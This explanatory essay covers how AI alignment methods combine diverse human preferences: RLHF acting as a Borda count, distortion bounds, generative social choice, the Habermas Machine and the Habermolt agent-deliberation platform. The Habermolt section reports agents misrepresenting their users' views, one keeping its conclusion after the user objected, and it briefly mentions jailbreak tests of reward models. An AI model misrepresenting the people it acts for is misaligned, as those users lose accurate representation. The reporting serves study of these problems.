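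In the warehouse tests, the researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everybody did equally well relative to their own best and worst outcomes. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, adding up scores produced an index of 0.44, maximising the lowest score produced 0.29, and the Borda count and max-quantile both produced about 0.02. With ten people whose interests overlapped, adding up scores produced 0.20, maximising the lowest score 0.21, the Borda count 0.10 and max-quantile 0.06.

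But the researchers had given people's scores different scales at random, which puts any method that uses the raw scores at a disadvantage. If one person's larger numbers meant that incidents hurt them more, it could be right to give that person extra protection, and a method that ignored scale would not provide it.

Measuring by volume is not neutral either, because the result depends on how the options are listed. Suppose a resident cares only about getting the garden, and a lottery gives it a one-third chance. For the resident, this lottery is better than 56% of all lotteries over the three options. If the planners list the depot twice, once with an east entrance and once with a west entrance, the same one-third chance is better than 70% of all lotteries. The resident looks more satisfied although the garden is no likelier to win. The town would therefore have to agree on how to list the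 options before its agents could measure anyone's satisfaction.

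## Whose preferences win when one model is trained on everyone's?

A company that trains one chatbot on the judgments of thousands of people may end up combining those judgments with a voting rule called the Borda count, without anyone having chosen it. The rule follows from the way the company fits a statistical model to the judgments.

### From comparisons to a trained model

By 2024, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had become the leading AI companies' main method for aligning language models with human values, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). In the first step, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.

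Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score *r*. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It is the formula that described the nurse's noisy choices between the garden and the apartments, with the difference between two scores in place of *β* × gap:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely.

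Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the chance of each answer becomes proportional to

old chance × exp(*k* × *r*),

where *k* is larger if the penalty is weaker.

The formula gives each answer a single score, so it describes one person who is sometimes inconsistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If the nurse always picks the garden and her neighbour always picks the depot, the reward model treats their disagreement as one person wavering.

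### A Borda count nobody chose

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the developers did not record, the fitted scores rank the options exactly as the Borda count does. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of asking about every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

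The result holds because the best fit reproduces each option's average win rate against the others, and the Borda count is that win rate on a different scale. The fit may not match the results of individual contests. On the town's 19 ballots, the depot has one Borda point more than the garden, although it loses to the garden head to head. If the apartments score 0, the best fit gives the garden 0.28 and the depot 0.35. The reward model then predicts that 52% of residents prefer the depot to the garden, but only 47% do. It also understates the depot's lead over the apartments, which keeps the depot's average win rate correct.

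Training can magnify the small gap between 0.28 and 0.35. Suppose the language model starts out recommending each option a third of the time. With *k* = 10, it ends up recommending the depot 66% of the time and the garden 32%. With *k* = 50, it recommends the depot 97% of the time, even though a majority prefers the garden.

Small decisions about the data can reverse this result. If the town asked about the bus depot and the garden three times as often as about each of the other pairs, the garden would score highest instead of the depot. It would also score highest if the developers replaced the 19 answers on each pair with the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. Replacing the answers this way turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head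 contests they win.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner. Suppose the planners list the garden twice, with and without benches, and all 19 residents prefer it with benches. The garden with benches now wins 39 comparisons, and the depot wins 30. Copies are rare in elections, but a chatbot can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways. Developers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. This works if people are nearly indifferent between the copies, so it would not work for the two gardens, and someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

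None of this makes the Borda count a bad rule. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. The Borda count picks red, which the paper calls counterintuitive because most people rank blue first. But two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so red might be the better choice for a chatbot that answers everyone's political questions. The Borda count might also make the chatbot bland, because it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

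### When a few people care a great deal

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is harder to defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grants costs 80% of users one point of benefit and gives the other 20% a gain of 20 points. Mentioning the grants then benefits the average user by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers that omit them, so training teaches the chatbot to leave them out.

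Better statistical methods cannot solve this in general. The same paper proves that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce average welfare. They assume everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be added together. Each person chooses noisily according to their own Bradley–Terry model, and *β* again measures how closely choices follow utility. They measure the loss by distortion, the same worst-case ratio as in voting.

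Suppose *β* is 5, and a fifth of users value one particular answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four-fifths value that answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. The small group nearly always chooses its answer, while the large group chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits about 50–50 across all users. If each person makes one comparison, a developer can only guess which answer the small group favors, even though that answer's average value is two and a half times that of any other.

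Because of cases like this, every method that gets one comparison from each person has a distortion of at least

*D* = (*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

A method called Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly *D*. RLHF without a penalty for drifting has a distortion greater than *D* but at most *D*².

| *β* | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
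|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because noise in their choices carries information about how strongly they prefer one option. Someone who barely prefers an option will pick it only slightly more than half the time if they choose noisily, but every time if they choose perfectly, which hides how weak the preference is.

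When the language model's drift is limited, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with *β*, while that of Nash learning stays at *D*. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve an answer that the language model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but poorly fits the rare comparison between the two answers the language model does give, and its scores then determine which of those two answers training favors. Developers could avoid this problem by collecting comparisons of answers that the language model is likely to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case.

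### Overruling everybody

Real reward models cannot score each option independently, because they learn from the answers people have compared and must also score answers nobody has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that add up an option's features, each multiplied by a fitted weight. They tested these models against two conditions. Pareto optimality is Arrow's condition that a unanimous preference must prevail. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

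Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both. Suppose a reward model scores building plans by their homes and trees, and residents compare three plans:

- Large: 250 homes and 100 trees
- Medium: 150 homes and 100 trees
- Small: 50 homes and no trees

Sixty per cent of residents like homes and like trees twice as much, so they rank the plans large, medium, small. The others want as few homes as possible and don't care about trees, so they rank the plans the other way round. The medium plan beats the small one by the same margin as the large plan beats the medium one, so the fitted reward model scores the medium plan halfway between the other two. But going from small to medium adds 100 homes and 100 trees, while going from medium to large adds only 100 homes. Both steps can raise the score equally only if trees count for nothing. The model will therefore rank a plan with 40 homes and 500 trees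 below the small plan, though every resident prefers it to the small one.

Here the residents never compared the plan with 500 trees. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of fitting methods including Bradley–Terry, a reversal can occur even when the data includes everyone's answer on the pair in question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the two options in that proof differ by a vanishingly small amount, so the mistake would do little harm. Mistakes about options that nobody has compared can be much larger, as with the trees.

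Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. It fills each place in the ranking in turn, starting from the top, with the option that has the most head-to-head wins among those the reward model can put there, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. They present it as a theoretical result rather than a rival to RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a trainable reward model of the same additive kind that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting on artificial and real data.

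### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. One of their proposals adds a visible step to RLHF. Developers ask a jury, rather than one person, to rank each set of answers. They then combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule and train on the result. Another proposal trains a model to predict how people with various characteristics would rate an answer, then combines the predicted ratings of a sample that matches the population. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, such as mostly well-off students, but it would introduce all the errors of predicting people's ratings from their characteristics.

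Choosing a rule means choosing whom to protect. Suppose the town's chatbot can respond to a question about the council's housing policy by defending the policy, setting out both sides or declining to answer. The 19 residents fall into three groups, which rate these responses from 0 to 10:

| Group | Defend | Both sides | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 residents | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 residents | 2 | 9 | 5 |
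| 3 residents | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Setting out both sides has the highest average, at 7.2. RLHF under the Borda conditions would instead teach the chatbot to defend the policy.

Nash learning gives the same result here. It trains a language model whose answers people prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time, which amounts to the maximal lottery if there is no penalty for drifting. It therefore protects majorities. Of the 19 residents, 11 prefer a defence to anything else, so the other eight have no influence. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model varies its answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. That cannot be true in general, because with three options and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%.

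MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to protect the worst-off group. In the example, the model would decline to answer, since no group rates that response below 4. The 16 residents in the two larger groups would all have been much happier with a response that set out both sides. The outcome also depends on how the developers draw the groups. If they merge the groups of five and three residents into one group of eight, that group's average rating for setting out both sides is 6, and that response becomes the best one for the worst-off group.

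Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which shows developers where people disagree without requiring groups. The developers can then train on a low point in the range to protect people who would strongly object. The amount of protection depends on the point they choose. With accurate estimates of the residents' ratings, the lowest tenth would favour declining, while the lowest fifth would favour presenting both sides.

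They tested the idea on comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The standard reward model, trained on both kinds, preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers instead compared responses by a very low point in each one's estimated range of scores, that rate fell to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about political disagreement. The researchers also scored ready-made answers and did not train a chatbot.

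Separate models avoid the conflict by giving each group or person their favourite response. The 11 residents would hear a defence of the policy, the five would hear both sides, and the three would hear nothing. But people who already support the council would never hear the case against it. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another. The town also still has only one plot, so its 19 agents would again need a voting rule.

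### Letting the public write the principles

People could also agree on principles instead of comparing answers. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two outputs is better. Its inventors admitted choosing their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, trained a language model on principles drawn from public input.

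A written list of principles lets people see what they have agreed to. The nurse can read "present both sides of local disputes" and object to it, which she could hardly do with a reward model. But the principles will sometimes conflict, and someone then has to decide which takes priority. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters, each of which ranks the possible answers. The developers would then need a voting rule for principles, and they could run into the same problems the town had with its ballots.

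Public input at this stage also comes after many other decisions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list earlier decisions in which the public could have a say, including whether to build the system at all, what data to collect, who labels it, and what the system should aim for. They count everybody affected as a stakeholder and want the public to decide how much weight each group gets in each decision. They offer a framework rather than working procedures, and acknowledge that few of the people affected are experts in machine learning. Advocacy groups or regulators may have to speak for the public on technical choices, which would raise the question of how faithfully they represent it.

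Some decisions about AI do not require choosing whose preferences win, because a society may only have to settle which outputs are unacceptable and leave the rest to developers or users. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for ruling out an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

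Their rule for protecting minorities adapts the proportional veto core, under which any seven of the 19 residents could reject one of the three uses for the plot. In the new version, people can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable. Ten residents rank the apartments last. If at least seven of them find apartments unacceptable, the apartments are rejected. If only five do, the apartments remain an option. This prevents a group from vetoing something its members merely like least, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate their objections. On five datasets about elections, AI ethics and moral choices, rules that violate one of the three principles in theory also violated it in practice.

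### When standard training is good enough

A developer could reply that RLHF works, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* accepts that it has succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. If 18 of 19 people prefer a correct summary to a wrong one, almost any voting rule will choose the correct one. The worst cases that Gölz and colleagues describe also arise only with particular patterns of disagreement, and nobody has shown how common those patterns are among users of real chatbots.

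Theorists have identified conditions under which the standard method should do well. If raters share the same underlying scores and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise, the fit will recover those scores given enough data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when people's tastes differ, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility, as long as the differences are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Pell Grants break this condition because the large differences in benefit are all attached to one kind of answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single person judges each comparison. In the town, though, a randomly chosen resident would have only a 10 in 19 chance of preferring the garden to the depot, so a single answer would be weak evidence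 of what the majority prefers.

These conditions are least likely to hold in politics, but developers can check for hidden disagreement before training. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' test, the responses being scored explained at least 77% of the variation in scores when raters had followed one instruction, and 53% when the data mixed two. A similar drop on political questions would be a sign that raters disagreed in ways a single score didn't show. Developers could also ask each person for at least two comparisons and record that they came from the same person. Under some conditions, two linked comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of raters there are and how strongly they feel, which is impossible with single anonymous comparisons, however many are collected.

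## How can written opinions be combined into a collective statement?

So far, the council has decided what the residents can vote on. Suppose it instead asks each of them to write a paragraph about the plot. The nurse writes that she wants somewhere green to sit after a night shift, and her neighbour writes that his daughter can't afford to live in the town. Both might welcome apartments with a public garden on the roof. But neither suggested this and it was not on the council's list, so no voting rule could have chosen it.

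When there is no fixed list of options, somebody has to write candidate texts as well as choose among them. Residents can't rank every possible text, so the system has to predict how they would judge texts they haven't seen. Whoever writes these texts also gains some of the power that the agenda-setter had when majority preferences formed a cycle.

### Polis

On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements and anonymously mark whether they support the statements of others (Lazar and Manuali, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, 2024). The software then groups people who vote alike, and its report highlights the statements that the groups share and those that divide them. One project building on vTaiwan, a scheme for bringing public input into Taiwan's politics, used Polis to set priorities for AI policy and then had a language model summarise and group the arguments.

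Polis does not write compromises, so if no resident posts the idea of a roof garden, the report can't contain it, even if all 19 would have supported it. But a person wrote every statement on the list, and anyone who doubts that a statement is popular can look at the votes. A system that writes new statements doesn't offer this simple check.

### A statement for every twenty people

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a procedure that writes several statements, each representing an equal share of the people. They proved what the procedure would guarantee if a language model could answer two kinds of query perfectly, then tested how well a real model answered those queries.

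In the first kind, a discriminative query, the model predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. In the second, a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number *r*, and has to find the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. The model therefore only has to please one person when *r* is 1, but has to make the lowest rating as high as possible when *r* is the size of the whole set.

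Suppose a larger town asks 100 residents for their views and wants five statements, each representing 20 people. The procedure first picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is better than any other statement's, and matches it with the 20 people who rate it highest. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everyone is matched with a statement.

Suppose that 20 of the residents would all give a certain statement about gardens the top rating of 6. While all 20 are still waiting, the model can find a statement whose 20th-highest rating is 6, so the statement it returns must also have a 20th-highest rating of 6. The first of the 20 to be matched therefore gets a statement that she rates 6. One of them must be matched at some point, because the five rounds match all 100 people.

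Fish and colleagues call this guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires that people can be matched to statements in equal shares so that no group of 20 or more all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their own below it. This protects a group of exactly 20 rather weakly. If the nurse is one of the garden supporters but also loves a statement about homes for hospital staff, the procedure may match her with that one first. The other 19 are then too few to claim a statement, and the guarantee still holds because she rates her own statement highly.

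Larger like-minded groups do better, because at most 19 members of any such group can end up with a statement they rate lower than one they could all have shared. If 60 residents would all give the same statement about homes a 6, at least 41 of them must get a statement they rate 6. Each statement covers 20 people, so reaching those 41 takes at least three of the five statements.

The equal shares prevent a misleading list. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to the original paper, gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side would leave nobody out, but a reader might think the group was evenly split. The follow-up gives the list a word limit and requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the majority's opinion.

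### Five statements on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy with 100 Americans, balanced by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered open questions about abortion, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). GPT-4o then answered the queries, and the procedure produced five new statements. Three clearly supported legal abortion, and one opposed it. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship.

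A second sample of 100 people rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings. They chose the matches to make the average rating as high as possible, so most people were matched with a statement they already liked. For comparison, the researchers also simply gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked it for five representative statements. When matched the same way, 78 of the 100 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.31 for the procedure's statements and 5.15 for those from the simple request.

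The two lists differed more in whom they left out. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have given a certain rating to a statement on the other list but rated their own statement lower. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's list and nine for the simple one. A group would have needed 20 people to break the guarantee for either list, though a statement on neither list might have united a larger group.

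### What the predictions have to get right

The procedure can use inexact ratings if their order is right, including between people. If the model wrongly predicts that one of the 20 garden supporters would rate the garden statement 3, the statement's 20th-highest rating is calculated as 3 instead of 6, and the group may lose its place on the list.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o by hiding one of each person's five ratings and having the model predict it from the other four and the person's written answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. It did nearly as well when the two ratings were different people's ratings of the same statement, so its predictions did not depend only on which statements were popular.

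Writing the statements was harder to test. GPT-4o was poor at working out which 20 people might agree, so the researchers used a separate program to group people with similar views and had the model write a statement for each group. In tests with random groups of four, they scored each statement by the lowest rating any member would give it, and the new statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time. But the model predicted those ratings, so a statement it wrongly predicted members would like would also have scored well. Nobody can check whether a better statement exists, because that would mean searching every possible text.

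Boehmer and colleagues proved that a weaker version of the guarantee still holds despite such errors. It covers only groups that are larger than their fair share by some factor and would gain by more than some margin. With a factor of 1.5 and a margin of one point, for example, 30 people who would all rate a missing statement 6 could complain only if they all rated their own below 5. The factor and the margin both increase as the model's errors grow.

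The model's input also limits how many long opinions a query can include. Fish and colleagues proved that if each generative query can cover at most 16 of the 100 people, no procedure can guarantee a representative list, however many queries it makes. Covering a few more people per query would help in principle, but could take an impractical number of queries. Their proofs rely on strange populations in which almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. If real opinions vary in more orderly ways, such as along a few dimensions, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on how large the population is.

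For important decisions, they suggest having participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's. The town would adopt the list only if the votes on participants' statements didn't show that a large enough group had been ignored. The residents' real votes would catch at least some of the model's mistakes.

### The Habermas Machine

Five statements would help the council understand what residents think, but the town would still have to decide what to build. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that aims to produce one statement a whole group can support. It is called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

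The system worked with groups of about five people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model turned the opinions into 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to select the winning statement.

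The researchers repeated this several times to produce several winning statements, which the participants themselves then ranked. Each person criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system used the criticisms to write revised statements. After another round of ranking, participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The second model learned from people's rankings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use in RLHF. But it made a separate prediction for each person, based on what that person had written, and the researchers deliberately chose the voting rule that combined these predictions. Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

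### The Schulze method

The rule they chose, the Schulze method, starts from head-to-head votes and has a way of dealing with cycles. Suppose the system predicts these rankings of three statements for the town's 19 residents:

| Ranking, best to worst | Residents |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 8 |
| Y, Z, X | 5 |
| Z, X, Y | 6 |

X beats Y by 14–5, Y beats Z by 13–6, and Z beats X by 11–8. The method also counts indirect wins. X loses to Z directly, but it beats Y, which beats Z. The strength of a chain like this is the smallest number of winning votes in it, so X's chain to Z has a strength of 13. Z's only chain to X is its direct win, with a strength of 11, so the method places X above Z. It also places X above Y, because X's direct win has a strength of 14 and Y's chain to X through Z has a strength of 11. X therefore wins.

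Arrow's theorem still applies. If the system had not written Y, Z would have won 11–8, so the result depends on which candidate statements the model happens to write.

A language model asked for 16 statements may write several that are nearly identical. If only first choices counted, these would split their supporters' votes. Under the Schulze method, near-copies don't hurt each other, nor do they help each other as they can under the Borda count. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method when AI agents write and rank the statements for absent users.

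### Did people agree more?

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 participants. To compare the system with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each to write statements for the other five. These mediators got some training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

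None of the mediators were professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after criticism. The machine's lead is also small, so the stronger argument for using it may be that it takes seconds and could handle more people. Revision helped the machine. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, participants also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to new statements that ignored those criticisms.

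The researchers measured agreement by the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. If four people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. After people used the system, the gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can widen the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

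Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement. But agreement seems to have risen in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

A group of 200 people, representative of the British population, also used the system over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts. If several residents wrongly believed that the apartments would have subsidised rents, its statement could repeat the mistake and make it look like common ground.

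### Minorities and people who write badly

A system that looks for wide support might favour the majority. To test this, Tessler and colleagues measured how far each opinion and statement leaned towards yes or no, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement. Their weight rose to 36% in the statement written after the criticisms.

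People's own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved further when they had seen more statements leaning towards the majority, which is some evidence that repetition alone did not cause the shift.

A statement can take the right overall position and still leave out the minority's reasons. If one resident opposes the apartments because the only step-free path to the clinic crosses the plot, a statement that cites "some concerns about building" might score well on this measure without mentioning the path. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority's view. Jarrett and colleagues also suspected that their mediating model ignored outlying criticisms.

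These tests cover people who are outnumbered, but not people who find it hard to put their views in writing. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the system may misread such people, or people who write in non-standard English, and so favour those who express themselves well. The Schulze method would then count everyone's predicted ranking equally, but some of the rankings would be wrong. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest letting people correct the system's predictions, and having it ask further questions when those predictions are uncertain. Fish and colleagues had the model summarise everyone's answers before it wrote any statements, partly hoping to reduce bias from writing style.

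### From five people to a thousand

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for getting people to endorse its statements might write short, bland ones for a group of a thousand. It would also be hard to check whether such a statement reflected what people had written or opinions the model had made up.

One proposal is to split 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could check each step, since ten opinions or statements are few enough to read.

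But dividing people into groups can distort the result, as electoral districts can. If each stage followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The distortion would probably be smaller with the Habermas Machine because it looks for compromises, but the researchers have not yet tested this arrangement.

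### One statement or several

Nearly all the residents might endorse "the plot should serve local people", but the council would learn nothing from it. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. People may accept a text as a fair account of the discussion, and the text can also cover both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. A statement like this would be far more useful to the council, provided the system is rewarded for producing such statements and not just popular ones.

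Listing several statements makes disagreement easier to see, but it can also hide agreement. Suppose 100 residents form five groups of 20. Each group rates its own favourite statement 6, and all 100 residents would rate a statement supporting the roof garden 5. The procedure of Fish and colleagues would choose the five favourites and leave out the roof garden, because it prefers a statement that 20 people rate 6 to one that everybody rates 5, and a council that read only the list would think the town was deeply divided.

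A list is therefore better for a council that wants to know the range of opinion, while a single statement is better for a group that has to sign a shared text. The town could also ask for both and have all residents rate the compromise and every statement on the list.

Some critics object to giving AI this work at all. Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, where people with conflicting interests need a fair and transparent procedure. They see more promise in using them to strengthen informal public debate. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants never spoke to one another. This may have made them more candid, but as Tessler and colleagues concede, it gave them little chance to build the trust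 that people may need to carry out what they agreed on.

The two sides are closer on formal decisions than they seem, since Tessler and colleagues also want the machine's statements to be proposals that people can reject. If the system suggested the roof garden, the council could estimate its cost and add it to the ballot as a fourth option. The town would then have to choose a voting rule again.

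## What happens when agents deliberate and bargain for absent people?

The Habermas Machine still needs residents to write opinions, rank statements and criticise drafts. A nurse who works nights might do none of these. Her agent could do all three for her and also make deals, such as voting for a neighbour's parking scheme in return for his vote for the garden. Since late 2025, several groups have let agents deliberate, trade and spend money for real people.

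### Habermolt

Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and saves what seems worth keeping in a text file, which serves as its memory in every deliberation. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a shared position. It can also read everybody's opinions and propose a statement of its own. The Schulze method combines the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement. The nurse might never learn that the deliberation existed. If she sends her agent to a particular deliberation, it interviews her about the subject before writing anything.

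Deliberations have no rounds and usually no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking, and those agents can move it when they next run. This starting position can favour the current winner for a while, although Low and colleagues call it unbiased. Suppose ten agents rank a garden statement above an apartments statement, and nine rank apartments above the garden. A new statement proposing apartments with a roof garden goes between the two in all 19 rankings. It loses to the garden statement 10–9, even if every resident would like it best. It wins as soon as one of the ten agents moves it to the top.

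Low and colleagues could not directly measure whether agents working from memory alone expressed their users' own views, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users hosted themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably does not come from one model.

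Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly closer to everyone else's (correlation 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views were replacing the users'. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agreed to an interview may have had more unusual views to begin with. Habermolt also instructed its own agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging, which would make their texts more alike even where their users disagreed. Asking users to pick out their own agent's opinion from a set of five would be a more direct test.

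### Acceptable but vague

The winning statements were widely acceptable but gave officials little to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement on the same ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges. For each agent, a judge read the user's memory and opinion and chose between the statement being tested and a baseline that a model had written in one attempt. The judges also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily an official could act on each statement. "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" would rate a 2, while a statement that also said who must do what by when could rate a 4.

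| Method and judge | Preferred to the baseline | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process, GPT judge | 62% | 2.2 |
| Habermolt's own process, Claude judge | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific, GPT judge | 26% | 3.9 |
| One model told to be specific, Claude judge | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot easily be both representative and specific. This is plausible, since every added detail gives somebody a reason to object. Habermolt's winning statements were vague even though agents had instructions to rank vague statements low. But the estimated loss in representativeness from being specific depends heavily on the judge. It was 36 percentage points with the GPT model as judge and only six with the Claude model. No user judged the statements, so nobody knows which model was more accurate.

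### Few users make corrections

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them one recent action that a language model flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have checked them.

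The few corrections that Low and colleagues could examine show what agents got wrong. Some users softened claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents may have exaggerated because they were instructed not to hedge. Other users added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all. Rewriting did not always help. When one user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

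A correction usually updates the agent's memory, but it doesn't change what the agent has already said in other deliberations. If the nurse's agent has misdescribed her views on housing in 20 discussions, she has to find and fix each one herself. The platform also can't tell whether she is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. If she has changed her mind, the agent's earlier statements were accurate when it wrote them and perhaps should stand.

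### Agents built from parliamentary records

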